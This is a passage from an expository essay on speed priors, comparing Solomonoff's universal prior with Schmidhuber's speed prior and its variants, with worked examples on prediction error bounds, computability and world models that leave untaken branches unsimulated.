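# Speed Priors and Skipped Computation: When a Faster World Model Can Leave Branches Unsimulated

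## Predicting with programs as hypotheses

A speed prior is a rule for weighing rival explanations of data before the data come in. Each explanation is a computer program, and the rule gives more weight to programs that are short and quick to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a rule in *The Speed Prior* (2002) as an alternative to Ray Solomonoff's universal prior from the 1960s, which is based only on program length. Speed priors belong to algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex a thing is by the programs that produce it.

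### Programs and their lengths

Suppose someone records observations as they arrive, as a string of 0s and 1s. A program that prints a string is a hypothesis about where the observations come from. The program fits if its output begins with everything observed so far, and whatever it prints next is its prediction. Any mismatch between its output and the record refutes the hypothesis.

Prediction is difficult because many hypotheses can easily fit the same data. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, an earlier and longer report, uses the example of predicting the number that follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula n^5 − 5n^4 − 15n^3 + 125n^2 − 224n + 120 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, and it gives 250 for n = 5. People reject this formula because it is needlessly complicated, and the theory makes that judgment precise by measuring complexity.

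The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares two strings of a thousand digits each. One is a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The other is random, so even its shortest program is about as long as the digits themselves, roughly 3,300 bits.

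A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the theory measures length on one fixed reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run programs written for any other. Switching machines changes a string's complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between them, which hardly matters for long strings. But it can reverse the order of two programs whose lengths differ by a few bits, so an argument that relies on such a small difference depends partly on the choice of machine. In the extreme case, a machine with some long string built into it gives that string a complexity of 1, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that there is no rigorous definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude such tricks.

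### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's proposal was to keep every program that fits the data and to weight each by its length. His universal prior, M, gives a string x the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Every extra bit of length halves a program's weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gives an equivalent definition of M(x) as the probability that a universal machine prints something starting with x when fair coin tosses supply its program. A given program of 10 bits comes up with probability 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. No program in the sum is the beginning of another, so the weights never add up to more than one. The sum includes programs that print more than x because a program that stopped at the end of the data would predict nothing.

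The probability that symbol a comes after data x is M(xa)/M(x). This is the share of the weight of programs printing x that belongs to programs printing a next. These shares add up to slightly less than one because, as *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* explains, some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Rescaling the shares makes them add up to one without changing their ratios.

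M's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the correct ones for data from any computable source, as Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. This makes M attractive because nobody has to guess the right family of models in advance.

### Two programs and a thirteenth symbol

To see how the weights change, suppose that only two programs exist. Program A is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over forever. Program B is 14 bits long and prints the same first twelve symbols, then only 1s. The forecaster applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each program's weight by the probability the program gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.

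| | Program A (10 bits) | Program B (14 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from length alone | 1/1,024 | 1/16,384 |
| Share before any data | 16/17 (94%) | 1/17 (6%) |
| Share after twelve alternating symbols | 16/17 | 1/17 |
| Share if the thirteenth symbol is 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share if the thirteenth symbol is 1 | 0 | 1 |

After twelve observations, the odds are still 16 to 1, as set by the programs' lengths, because both programs gave every observed symbol a probability of one. The odds would be the same after twelve million such symbols, and would change only if the programs gave different probabilities to an observed symbol.

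Hypotheses can also assign probabilities to symbols. Suppose we add a 5-bit program C that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss. C starts with 32 times the weight of A, but each observed symbol halves C's weight. After twelve symbols C's weight is 2^(−17), and A's is 128 times larger.

### The mixture and the MAP model

In the example of A and B, a forecaster who has seen twelve symbols can predict the thirteenth with either the mixture or the MAP (*maximum a posteriori*) model. The mixture averages the predictions of all programs by their current weights, and so gives 0 a probability of 16/17 and 1 the remaining 6 per cent or so. The MAP model is the single program with the highest weight after the evidence. Here that is A, which predicts 0 with certainty, so a forecaster who uses it must switch to B if the next symbol is 1.

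Predicting with a single program takes far less computation than averaging over all of them, and *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* describes the MAP model as a common substitute when the mixture takes too much computation. However, the single model can make more errors. If the source is deterministic and the true program has prior weight w, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong next symbols add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole infinite future. According to *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, the corresponding bound for a single chosen model is exponentially worse, at 1/w. For a true program of 14 bits, the limits are about 9.7 for the mixture and on the order of 16,384 for the single model. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains the gap intuitively: an error by the mixture eliminates half of the hypotheses, while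 an error by the MAP model may eliminate only one, and the next model chosen can also be wrong. These bounds describe worst cases. The larger one is unavoidable for some classes of models, but under suitable assumptions, such as independent observations and a reasonable prior, the single model does about as well as the mixture.

The mixture and the MAP model also differ on questions that the data have never tested. The mixture combines the predictions of all the programs that the data have not ruled out, while the MAP model returns whatever its single program predicts.

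### Why no program computes M

M(x) can be approximated from below by running all programs a few steps at a time, in turn, and adding 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one of them has printed x. The total never falls, and it tends to M(x). But nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing so far may print x later or never. Schmidhuber points out in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that no computable rule can determine how long to wait, since such a rule would make M computable.

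Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that M is not computable. Suppose some program did compute M. A second program could then use it to calculate, at each step, the probability that M gives to a 1, and print 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. M gives each printed symbol a probability of at most one half, so after t symbols its weight for the string is at most 2^(−t). But the second program has a fixed length c and prints this string, so it alone contributes 2^(−c) to the weight, however long the string grows. Once t exceeds c, the weight would have to be both less than 2^(−c) and at least 2^(−c), which is impossible, so no program can compute M.

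The construction works against other forecasters too. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it cannot predict at all, so any computable replacement for M must fail on some sequences. Generating such a sequence this way takes a lot of computation, because the program has to run the predictor at every step. This suggests that a computable prior's failures would do the least harm on data that take a long time to compute.

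### Short to describe, slow to compute

Running time does not affect a program's weight in M. A program that prints its output immediately has the same weight as one of equal length that first runs for longer than the age of the universe.

A string of a million bits can show, for each of a million chess positions in some fixed order, whether White can force a win. A program of perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits could hold the rules of chess and compute the whole string by exhaustive search, though on any existing computer this would take longer than the sun will last. M gives the string a weight of at least 2^(−length of that program), far more than the 2^(−1,000,000) or so that a typical random string of the same length receives. Such data have great "logical depth", which is the running time of the shortest program that prints them.

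Schmidhuber (2002) argues that such data should not count as simple. In a lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he says that most of the data a person's computer generates take microseconds, some take seconds, a few files take hours, and very few take days. He gives a more theoretical reason in *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003), where he assumes that a machine generates the observed data deterministically and finds it plausible that the machine has limited computing resources. If so, data that take long to compute should be rare, and a prior should give them little weight. Under his speed prior, the combined weight of all data that need more than n steps falls in proportion to 1/n.

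How much this complaint matters depends on what one wants from a prior. It does not show that M predicts badly. M's convergence guarantee covers sequences that are quick to compute as well as slow ones, and the weight M gives to slow programs adds only a limited number of errors. Someone who does not share the assumption about the machine behind the data may see the mismatch with intuition as a matter of taste. A simpler reason to penalize running time is that M cannot be computed, and the penalty is one way to get a prior that a computer can evaluate.

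### Adding actions

Unlike the forecaster described so far, which only observes, an agent also acts, and its actions affect what it observes. In the standard set-up, which Leike and Hutter use, the agent chooses an action in each cycle and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of these actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far.

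A hypothesis must now be a world model, a program that takes actions as input and outputs predicted observations and rewards. Its output at any step may depend on the actions up to that step but not on later ones. As before, each program's initial weight depends on its length, and the weight then changes according to how well the program predicted what the agent received, given the actions the agent took. Unlike a program that prints one string, a world model specifies predictions for every sequence of actions it could be given, including the many that no agent will ever carry out.

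An agent in a corridor opens one of two doors each morning. It has always found a lit room and a reward of 1 behind the left door, and its policy is to open that door every day. A branch is the course of events that follows from one particular sequence of actions (or of chance outcomes, if the world is random). The corridor has eight branches over three days, from left-left-left to right-right-right. Over twenty days it has 1,048,576, of which the agent experiences one.

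On-policy predictions concern the actions that the current policy takes, which here means opening the left door. Off-policy predictions concern the actions it does not take, which here means anything involving the right door. Which predictions count as on-policy depends on the policy, so if the agent started opening the right door on Sundays, predictions about what lies behind it on Sundays would become on-policy.

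Two world models of this corridor both return the lit room and a reward of 1 for the left door. For the right door, the first model computes in detail what is there, which may be a broom cupboard or a city of a million people. The second returns a blank observation and a reward of zero, and computes nothing further. Both models fit the agent's whole history equally well, so the odds between them stay where the prior put them, as with programs A and B before the thirteenth symbol. Under M those odds depend on the lengths of the two programs. Under a speed prior they also depend on the running times, so the long time needed to compute a city would count against the first model.

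When does penalizing running time favour a world model that doesn't compute the branches nobody takes? Does such a model still correctly predict what actually happens?

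## Schmidhuber's speed prior

Schmidhuber's speed prior comes from a procedure called FAST, which runs every possible program and gives short programs more time than long ones. The prior gives a high weight to data that short programs print early in FAST's run.

### From Levin's universal search to FAST

FAST adapts Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, which handles problems whose answers are easy to check. To factor a large number, for example, the search runs all programs side by side and checks their outputs by multiplication. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time. If some 20-bit program can factor the number in t steps, the search finds the factors in roughly 2^20 × t steps, plus the time for checking. That is about a million times as long, but the multiplier stays the same for larger numbers, and nobody needs to know in advance which program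 works.

Schmidhuber wanted to generate universes rather than solve problems. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he suggested that computing every computable universe may take much less information than computing only ours. A program that runs all programs is very short, while a program for one particular universe must also contain the information that identifies it. His method at the time ran the first program on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on, so the thousandth program got one step in 2^1000.

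Schmidhuber (2000) announced a better schedule, called FAST and based on Levin's search, in a mailing list message titled *on formally describable universes and measures*. He describes FAST in the report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, and his 2002 paper on the speed prior grew out of that part of the report. FAST allots time by a program's length instead of its place in a list. The thousandth program in a list ordered by length may have only 12 bits, and FAST gives a 12-bit program about one step in 4,096.

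### The phases of FAST

FAST works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits from the beginning for 2^(i − length of p) steps. Each new phase therefore doubles the running time of every program from the previous phase and adds the programs one bit longer than the previous limit, which run for one step each.

Suppose a toy machine has only three valid programs: P is 0, Q is 10 and R is 110. The data so far are 01. P needs 16 steps to print 01, Q needs 4 and R needs 2.

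| | P (1 bit) | Q (2 bits) | R (3 bits) | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1 step | – | – | 1 |
| Phase 2 | 2 steps | 1 step | – | 3 |
| Phase 3 | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step | 7 |
| Phase 4 | 8 steps | 4 steps, prints 01 | 2 steps, prints 01 | 14 |
| Phase 5 | 16 steps, prints 01 | 8 steps, prints 01 | 4 steps, prints 01 | 28 |

P is the shortest program but prints the data last, because it is slow. In general, a program that needs t steps first prints the data in phase length + log2(t), rounded up to a whole number. The Levin complexity of x, written Kt(x), is the lowest value of length + log2(t) among all programs that print x. In this example, Kt(01) is 4, and both Q and R reach that value.

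Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total, because the shares 2^(−length) add up to at most one, like the weights in M. FAST therefore prints any string as quickly as the fastest program for it would alone, up to a constant factor that depends on that program's length and not on how much it prints.

### The weight of a single program

The speed prior, S, gives phase i a weight of 2^(−i) and each program within a phase a weight of 2^(−length):

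S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output in phase i begins with x).

On the toy machine, phases 1 to 3 add nothing to S(01). Phase 4 adds 1/16 × (1/4 + 1/8), or 3/128. From phase 5 on, all three programs print the data. Those phases have a combined weight of 1/16, so they add 1/16 × 7/8, or 7/128. The total is 10/128, or 5/64.

The same sum can be split by program. A program first prints x in some phase k, and it prints x again in every later phase. The weights of phase k and all later phases add up to 2 × 2^(−k), so the program contributes 2 × 2^(−k) × 2^(−length). Since k is length + log2(t), rounded up, 2^(−k) is about 2^(−length)/t. The program's weight is therefore about

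2^(−2 × length) / t,

give or take a factor of two. Filan and colleagues prove the same result, that S(x) equals the sum of 2^(−2 × length)/t over all programs that print x, up to a constant factor.

In the example, P and Q each contribute 1/32 and R contributes 1/64, so they have 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the weight. Under M they would have 57, 29 and 14 per cent. Q finishes one phase earlier than P, but P is one bit shorter, so they have equal weight under the speed prior.

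A program's length reduces its weight in two ways. A longer program gets a smaller share of the computing time in each phase, so it needs a later phase to finish, and later phases have less weight. It also has less weight within the phase in which it finishes.

Schmidhuber gives an equivalent definition of S by coin tosses, which makes the two penalties easier to see. His algorithm GUESS first draws a time budget by tossing a coin until it comes up heads. If this takes i tosses, the budget is 2^i steps, so doubling the budget halves its probability. GUESS then runs a program, choosing each bit by coin toss when the machine reads it. GUESS halves the remaining budget at each new bit, because the program could continue in two ways. To run a particular program for t steps, GUESS must toss all its bits correctly, which has probability 2^(−length). It must also have drawn a budget of about 2^length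 × t steps, which has probability of about 2^(−length)/t. S(x) is the probability that the output of GUESS starts with x. Schmidhuber had used almost the same algorithm in experiments to find the weights of small neural networks before he connected it to a prior.

Under S, then, a program with one extra bit must run four times as fast to have the same weight. With ten extra bits, it must run about a million times as fast. Taking 10^40 steps instead of one lowers a program's weight only about as much as adding 66 bits to its length. If leaving something out of a model requires extra code, the time saved must be very large to offset the added length.

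### An objection about random strings

Within two weeks of the announcement, a reader of the mailing list objected to the double penalty, and Schmidhuber quoted and answered the objection in *Re* (2000). M gives a random string of n bits a weight of about 2^(−n), but S gives it only about 2^(−2n). The critic accepted that a prior might favour strings that are fast to compute, but saw no reason to make random strings so much less likely than necessary. A program can print a random string quickly if it contains the string and copies it out.

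The critic also suspected that this is why Schmidhuber expects apparent randomness in nature to come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output only looks random. Schmidhuber replied that the other priors also give vanishing probability to truly random universes. He said S differs from them because, under S, the generator is likely to be fast as well as short.

This reply supports penalizing time, but it doesn't explain why length should be penalized twice. Schmidhuber's requirement that slow data be improbable doesn't make the double penalty necessary either, because a variant of S by Filan and colleagues meets that requirement while penalizing length only once.

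### Slow data share a weight of about 1/n

Schmidhuber began with a requirement and designed the speed prior, S, to meet it. As he first stated it, all data that the most efficient method cannot compute within n steps should have a combined prior probability inversely proportional to n. That method is FAST. Each phase of FAST takes about twice as many steps as the one before, so S gives each phase half the weight of the previous one.

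S meets the requirement because any data that FAST has not printed by the end of phase k get weight only from later phases, and the weights of those phases add up to 2^(−k). Within a phase, the weights of all programs add up to at most one, however many strings they print. So these data together have a weight of at most 2^(−k), if we count a string and its continuations only once. FAST finishes phase k within n = 2^(k+1) steps, so this limit equals 2/n.

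For example, FAST finishes phase 20 within about two million steps, and everything it has not printed by then has a combined weight of at most one in a million. The derivation gives an upper limit, so Schmidhuber writes in his 2003 summary that the combined probability is "at most inversely proportional" to the time.

M has no such limit. The long search that produces the table of chess positions lowers the table's weight under S but not under M.

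The same derivation shows that a computer can calculate S to any accuracy, which is not possible with M. After the first 30 phases, for example, all the remaining phases can add at most 2^(−30), or about one in a billion, to S(x).

### Prediction with S

Prediction with S works as it does with M, except that the odds between two programs can change even if both have predicted everything correctly. This is because a program's weight depends on t, the time it takes to print the data so far, and t grows as data arrive.

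Suppose two programs have equal length and print the same symbols. One takes 100 × n steps to print n symbols, and the other takes n^2 steps. After 100 symbols, both have taken 10,000 steps and have equal weight. After 10,000 symbols, the first has taken a million steps and the second a hundred million, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of the first. If the second program were always ten times slower than the first, the odds would stay at 10 to 1.

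Schmidhuber proves a general version of this. Suppose some program prints the first n symbols of the data within f(n) steps, and g grows faster than f. As n grows, the combined weight of the programs that need at least g(n) steps tends to zero relative to that of those that take at most f(n) steps. There may be infinitely many slow programs, but their weights from length alone add up to at most one, and S divides each weight by at least g(n). In the long run, the likely continuations are those that a fast program computes. To predict, Schmidhuber chooses the continuation y with the lowest Kt(xy).

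Schmidhuber uses a theorem of Hutter's about mixtures to show how well S predicts. Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a correct guess and 1 for an error. Suppose the data come from a distribution S′ that S dominates, meaning that S(x) is never less than some fixed fraction of S′(x). The extra loss from predicting with S instead of S′ is then at most on the order of the square root of the total loss from predicting with S′. If predicting with S′ would lead to a total loss of 10,000, using S would add at most on the order of 100, multiplied by a constant that depends on the fixed fraction.

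The bound depends on where the data come from. Schmidhuber applies it to data from a source that itself meets the 1/n requirement. He argues that S dominates the resulting distribution even if the source runs an inefficient program or a different computer. But S does not dominate the distribution of fair coin tosses. A fair coin gives every string of n tosses a probability of 2^(−n), while S gives a typical one about 2^(−2n). Filan and colleagues prove further bounds in their paper, and when they wrote it they knew of no others for Schmidhuber's prior. The original guarantee therefore reassures only those who already believe that slow data are rare, so the quality of Schmidhuber's argument for this belief matters.

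### The argument from limited resources

Schmidhuber bases his argument on the two assumptions mentioned earlier, that a machine deterministically generates everything we observe and that its resources are limited.

Solomonoff needed only a weaker form of the first assumption, namely that a program can compute the probabilities of what happens. Schmidhuber prefers the stronger form because a random string has no description shorter than itself, so true randomness doesn't satisfactorily explain anything. He also says that no physical evidence counts against the stronger form.

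The absence of contrary evidence is weak support, though, and physicists generally take events such as the decay of a neutron to be random. Schmidhuber replies that data can look random and still come from a short program, as the second billion binary digits of π do. This shows that the assumption is possible but also makes the assumption hard to test. A physicist who fails to find the hidden program may not have searched long enough, and Schmidhuber concedes that nobody can say in advance how long the search would take.

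To explain why the computer's limits matter, Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes, perhaps while searching for something else. A programmer with limited time would use FAST, since no other method is faster by more than a constant factor. Someone living in one of these universes knows that the computer has run long enough to produce her, but doesn't know which phase it has reached. Schmidhuber thinks she should consider late phases unlikely, because people tend to undertake a search less often the more resources it requires.

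In Schmidhuber's argument, the amount of computation a universe needs matters because it affects which universes the computer runs before the programmer stops it. This holds even though we would see exactly what we see now if the computer took a thousand years to calculate each second of our lives. If the programmer stops after phase 40, a universe that needs phase 41 never exists, while a universe that needs only phase 10 has run 31 times. An inhabitant who does not know when the programmer will stop has reason to think that she lives in one of the universes that need less computation.

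This answer seems right to me only on its own terms, as an argument about how a particular kind of computer would behave.

The argument requires a real computer with finite computing resources and a schedule like that of FAST. A programmer who cared about one slow universe could run only that one, and the computing time needed for the others would then be irrelevant. Someone who doubts that such a computer exists can still use S because it is computable, but the argument gives them no reason to think that slow explanations are less likely to be true.

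Even a limited budget implies only that the weight of histories that take long to compute must eventually fall to zero. The weight need not fall as 1/n; it could fall as 1/n^2, for example. Schmidhuber says only that inverse proportion seems to make sense. He also notes an odd consequence of it, which is that the expected running time of GUESS is infinite. A budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^(−i), so each possible budget adds one step to the average, and there are infinitely many possible budgets. A weight that fell as 1/n^2 would give a finite average, which fits a computer with limited resources better. One point in favour of 1/n is that it avoids a sharp cut-off. Schmidhuber regards the usual cut-offs as arbitrary, including the one in computer science that admits only programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.

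### Which machine, and which resource?

The number of steps a program takes depends on the machine that runs it. Schmidhuber argues that if our universe runs on a different machine from the one we use to define S, the prior defined on that machine is not essentially different from S. This holds if each machine can simulate the other with a short translating program and a constant-factor slowdown, because every weight then changes by at most a constant factor.

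But simulating one machine on another can slow a program down by more than that. Schmidhuber recommends Turing machines with several work tapes because a one-tape machine can need the square of the number of steps they take. A program that takes a million steps on one machine might take a trillion on the other, which would make its weight a million times smaller, and the loss grows as more data arrive. M does not have this problem because it ignores running time.

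Quantum computers make the choice harder still, because for some tasks they need far fewer steps than any known program on an ordinary computer. A prior that counts steps on an ordinary machine gives little weight to a world in which large-scale quantum computers work. Schmidhuber accepts this and, in his lecture for Serious Science, predicts that they won't work well.

A computer can run out of memory as well as time. Penalizing time also limits memory, since a Turing machine can reach only a few new memory cells in each step, but the reverse is not true. An exhaustive search of chess takes extremely long but needs little memory, because it can follow one line of play at a time and reuse the same cells for the next. A prior that penalized only memory would hardly penalize the table of chess positions. It would also do little to favor world models that skip branches over those that compute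 them one after another.

Schmidhuber suggests that our universe might run on many simple processors working in parallel, each interacting with only a few neighbours. If every region of the world had its own processor, leaving out a distant city would save work but hardly any elapsed time. But S counts the instructions of a single machine, so simulating the city adds to the running time whether or not anyone ever visits it.

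## Other ways to charge for computing time, and what each can guarantee

Schmidhuber's speed prior, S, gives a program a weight of about 2^(−2 × length)/t, where t is its running time. Other priors penalize running time differently. One way to compare them is by their exchange rate, the amount of running time a program must save to offset one extra bit of length.

### Four prices for time

Levin's complexity Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Filan and colleagues turn that sum directly into a weight and call the resulting prior S_Kt:

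S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p)/t over all programs p that print x, where t is the number of steps p takes.

S_Kt penalizes length only once, so a program with one extra bit must run twice as fast to keep its weight, instead of four times as fast under S. On the toy machine, S_Kt gives programs P, Q and R 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the weight, while S gives them 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

A hard time limit gives a program the weight 2^(−length) if it finishes within a fixed number of steps, and zero otherwise. A geometric penalty gives it the weight 2^(−length) × β^t, where t is the number of steps it runs and β is slightly below 1, so each step lowers the weight by the same percentage.

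| Prior | Weight of a program | Saving in time that pays for one extra bit | Extra bits that cost as much as running for 1,000,000 steps instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−length) | No saving is enough | 0 |
| S | about 2^(−2 × length)/t | Three quarters of the time | 5 |
| S_Kt | 2^(−length)/t | Half of the time | 10 |
| Geometric, β = 0.9999 | 2^(−length) × β^t | 6,931 steps | 144 |
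| Hard limit of 100,000 steps | 2^(−length) or 0 | Only a saving that brings the program under the limit | No number is enough |

Because Kt counts only the logarithm of the running time, even a very long search adds little to it. Suppose the exhaustive search behind the table of chess positions takes 10^50 steps. That adds only 166 to the program's length of perhaps tens of thousands of bits, so the million-bit table still has a low Kt. Under a hard time limit that excludes the search, the shortest remaining program may be almost as long as the table itself.

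### Kt and the length of a search

Kt(x) also measures how long it takes to find a program for x, since FAST first prints x after roughly 2^Kt(x) steps. Anyone can therefore calculate Kt(x) by running FAST until x appears, whereas no program computes the Kolmogorov complexity K(x).

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) starts from Levin's universal search, which takes up to twice as long for every extra bit in the description of the best special-purpose solver. Past experience can shorten that description, for example by supplying reusable parts. Achille and Soatto show that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the number of bits of information that the past data share with the solution. If the data save 15 bits, the search runs 32,768 times faster. This logarithm cannot exceed the complexity of the process that generates the problems, so experience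 can provide little speed-up when that process is very simple.

Their result concerns time, not accuracy. It applies to a solver that can test an answer as soon as it finds one, but a forecaster cannot check a prediction about tomorrow's observation until tomorrow. The number of errors matters for a forecaster, and the 2016 theorems of Filan and colleagues put a bound on that number.

### What S_Kt predicts well

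S_Kt meets Schmidhuber's requirement that data that take long to compute be improbable. If no program can print a string within t steps, S_Kt divides the weight of every program that prints it by more than t. Before this division, the weights depend only on program length and add up to at most one, so all such strings together have a weight of at most 1/t. As with S, programs that take much longer than the fastest ones lose their influence as the data grow. When Filan and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no priors other than S and S_Kt with both properties.

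S_Kt also gives random strings more weight, which answers the objection from the critic on the mailing list. A random string of n bits gets a weight of about 2^(−n), divided by some fixed power of n, instead of 2^(−2n).

The main theorem covers random sources. Its condition is that a program can calculate the probability of any string, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. Let L be the total loss that a forecaster who knows the source expects over n predictions, with each loss between 0 and 1. A forecaster who uses S_Kt then expects to lose at most

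2D + 2√(L × D)

more, where D grows in proportion to log n. Solomonoff's prior, M, satisfies the same formula with a D that stays below a constant, so S_Kt's bound is worse only by a logarithmic factor.

Suppose the forecaster who knows the source has a loss of 10,000 over a million predictions. If D is the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8, using S_Kt adds at most about 771 to that loss. If D were 1, it would add at most 202. The true constants depend on the source and can be much larger, because D includes the length of the program that calculates the probabilities.

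If the source is deterministic and the informed forecaster makes no errors, L is zero and the limit is 2D. The number of errors then grows at most as log n. Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's prior has the same guarantee for deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time.

### Why the errors grow so slowly

Filan and colleagues derive these results from a general bound on losses, but a shorter argument works for plain errors on a deterministic sequence. If a program of length l takes t steps to print the first n symbols, S_Kt gives those symbols a weight of at least 2^(−l)/t, because this program alone contributes that much.

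The same weight is at most the product of the probabilities that S_Kt gave to each symbol in turn. A forecaster who always predicts the more likely symbol is wrong only when the actual symbol had a probability of one half or less, so each error at least halves the product. After e errors the weight is at most 2^(−e), so e cannot exceed l + log2(t).

For a 100-bit program that takes n^2 steps, this allows at most 140 errors in the first million predictions, and the second million raises the limit by two. Schmidhuber's prior counts the program's length twice, which makes the limit about 240. Under M, the limit would be 100 for a sequence of any length.

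A program can imitate a random source by reading coin tosses and converting them into data with the right probabilities. The coin tosses count as part of the program's length, and it has to read about log2(1/q) of them to print a string that the source produces with probability q. S_Kt therefore gives the string a weight of about q divided by some power of n, and the logarithm of that power of n is the log n in the theorem.

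Schmidhuber's prior counts those coin tosses twice, so the weight is closer to q^2. For a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, a typical q is about 2^(−469), and q^2 is 2^(−938). The gap widens with every toss, so the proof no longer gives a useful bound. Filan and colleagues suspect that no such bound holds for S but leave the question open. A rough calculation suggests that the forecaster could become far too confident, because squaring the probabilities turns odds of 9 to 1 on heads into 81 to 1.

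### What the calculations cost

S_Kt has the stronger guarantee, but the known methods for calculating it are much slower. The weight of an n-bit string under S can be as low as about 2^(−2n), so estimating it to within a fixed percentage takes roughly 2n phases of FAST. The total time is exponential in n. Ignoring powers of n, a 20-bit string takes on the order of 2^40 steps, or a trillion.

The same method takes doubly exponential time for S_Kt, because S_Kt gives long programs more weight. After k phases, the programs that FAST has not yet finished could still have a combined weight of about 1/k. To make this small compared with 2^(−n), k has to be about 2^n, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. A string of 20 bits would therefore need about a million phases and about 2^1,000,000 steps. These figures are upper limits, and a better method might need less time.

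No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. Filan and colleagues prove this with the kind of argument that Leike and Hutter used against M. If a polynomial-time program could estimate S_Kt, it could be used to print, also in polynomial time, a sequence on which a forecaster using S_Kt gets every symbol wrong. But the theorem allows only logarithmically many errors on a sequence that can be printed in polynomial time.

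Estimation takes less time on easy data. If some program prints a sequence in polynomial time, a computer can estimate S along that sequence in polynomial time and S_Kt in exponential time. Easy data have a high weight, so FAST reaches the important programs in an early phase.

Predicting the next symbol also requires evaluating the symbol that does not come next. A program for that continuation can copy the true program, stop after n symbols and print the other symbol, using about 2 × log2(n) extra bits to specify where to stop. Since S penalizes each bit twice, the program's weight is lower by a factor of n^4. The calculation takes correspondingly longer but remains polynomial.

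### Zero weight for the truth

Every program needs at least one step for each symbol it prints, so under S_Kt, the combined weight of all programs that print the first n symbols of a sequence is at most 1/n. The same bound holds for S, up to a constant factor. Both priors therefore give every infinite sequence a probability of zero, including the one that the data follow. But M gives a computable sequence a positive probability, because the weight of a program that prints it doesn't fall as n grows.

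Proofs that a Bayesian forecaster learns the truth often require the truth to have a positive prior probability. That condition is not necessary here, because the mixture's errors depend on the logarithm of the weight it gives the truth. If that weight falls as 1/n, the limit on errors rises only as log n, so the proportion of wrong predictions tends to zero.

The MAP model lacks this protection because its error bound depends on 1/w itself, where w is the weight of the true program. Under a speed prior, w is at most 1/n after n symbols, so the bound allows at least n errors in n predictions and therefore guarantees nothing.

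An artificial set of programs shows that the failure can be total. The data are an endless run of zeros. Program T prints zeros forever but takes n^4 steps to print n symbols. For each k, program R_k takes one step per symbol and prints zeros everywhere except for a 1 in position k. Based on length alone, and leaving out a common factor, T has weight 1 and R_k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)).

After 100 zeros, dividing by running time leaves T with a weight of 1/100,000,000. R_101 has a weight of 1/1,030,200, about 97 times as much, and no other program has more, so R_101 is the MAP model. It predicts a 1. When another zero arrives, R_102 becomes the MAP model and also wrongly predicts a 1. The MAP model mispredicts every symbol from the fourth on.

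The mixture predicts these data well. After 100 zeros, R_102, R_103 and all the later programs still predict a zero, and together they have about a hundred times the weight of R_101. The mixture therefore gives the next zero a probability of about 99 per cent, even though T contributes almost nothing to that probability.

If we ignored running time, T would have the highest weight from the start, and the MAP model would make no errors. The errors come from combining a penalty on growing running time with choosing a single model. A universal machine also has a fast program that prints zeros forever, so this particular failure wouldn't occur there. The example shows only that a general guarantee for the MAP model needs a further condition.

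### Charging once for a limit

A geometric penalty on total running time makes this problem worse. With β = 0.9999, a correct model that needs 10,000 steps per symbol loses the equivalent of 1.44 bits per symbol. A model that treats each symbol as a fair coin toss loses one bit per symbol for its poor predictions and very little for its running time. The coin model's advantage therefore keeps growing with the data, and even the mixture would fail to learn the correct model.

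The remedy is to penalize a cap on running time instead of the time used so far. Suppose an agent interacts with the world in episodes of fixed length. Each world model has a cap of c steps per episode, and its prior weight is 2^(−length) × β^c. This penalty applies once, however many episodes follow, so the model's weight may start very low but does not shrink further while the model predicts correctly. The true model keeps a positive weight as long as it can run within some finite cap, and the usual guarantees for a MAP model can apply again.

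The choice of β then matters a great deal. With β = 0.9999, a cap of 10 million steps carries the same penalty as 1,443 bits of length. The agent adopts the model only once the evidence outweighs that penalty, and until then it may rely on faster but less accurate models.

### One limit for every program

A hard time limit can replace a penalty that grows with running time. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, note that Solomonoff suggested such a limit in 1964 because he knew that no program could carry out his original method. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Levin's Kt, despite the similar notation, has no fixed limit and adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length.

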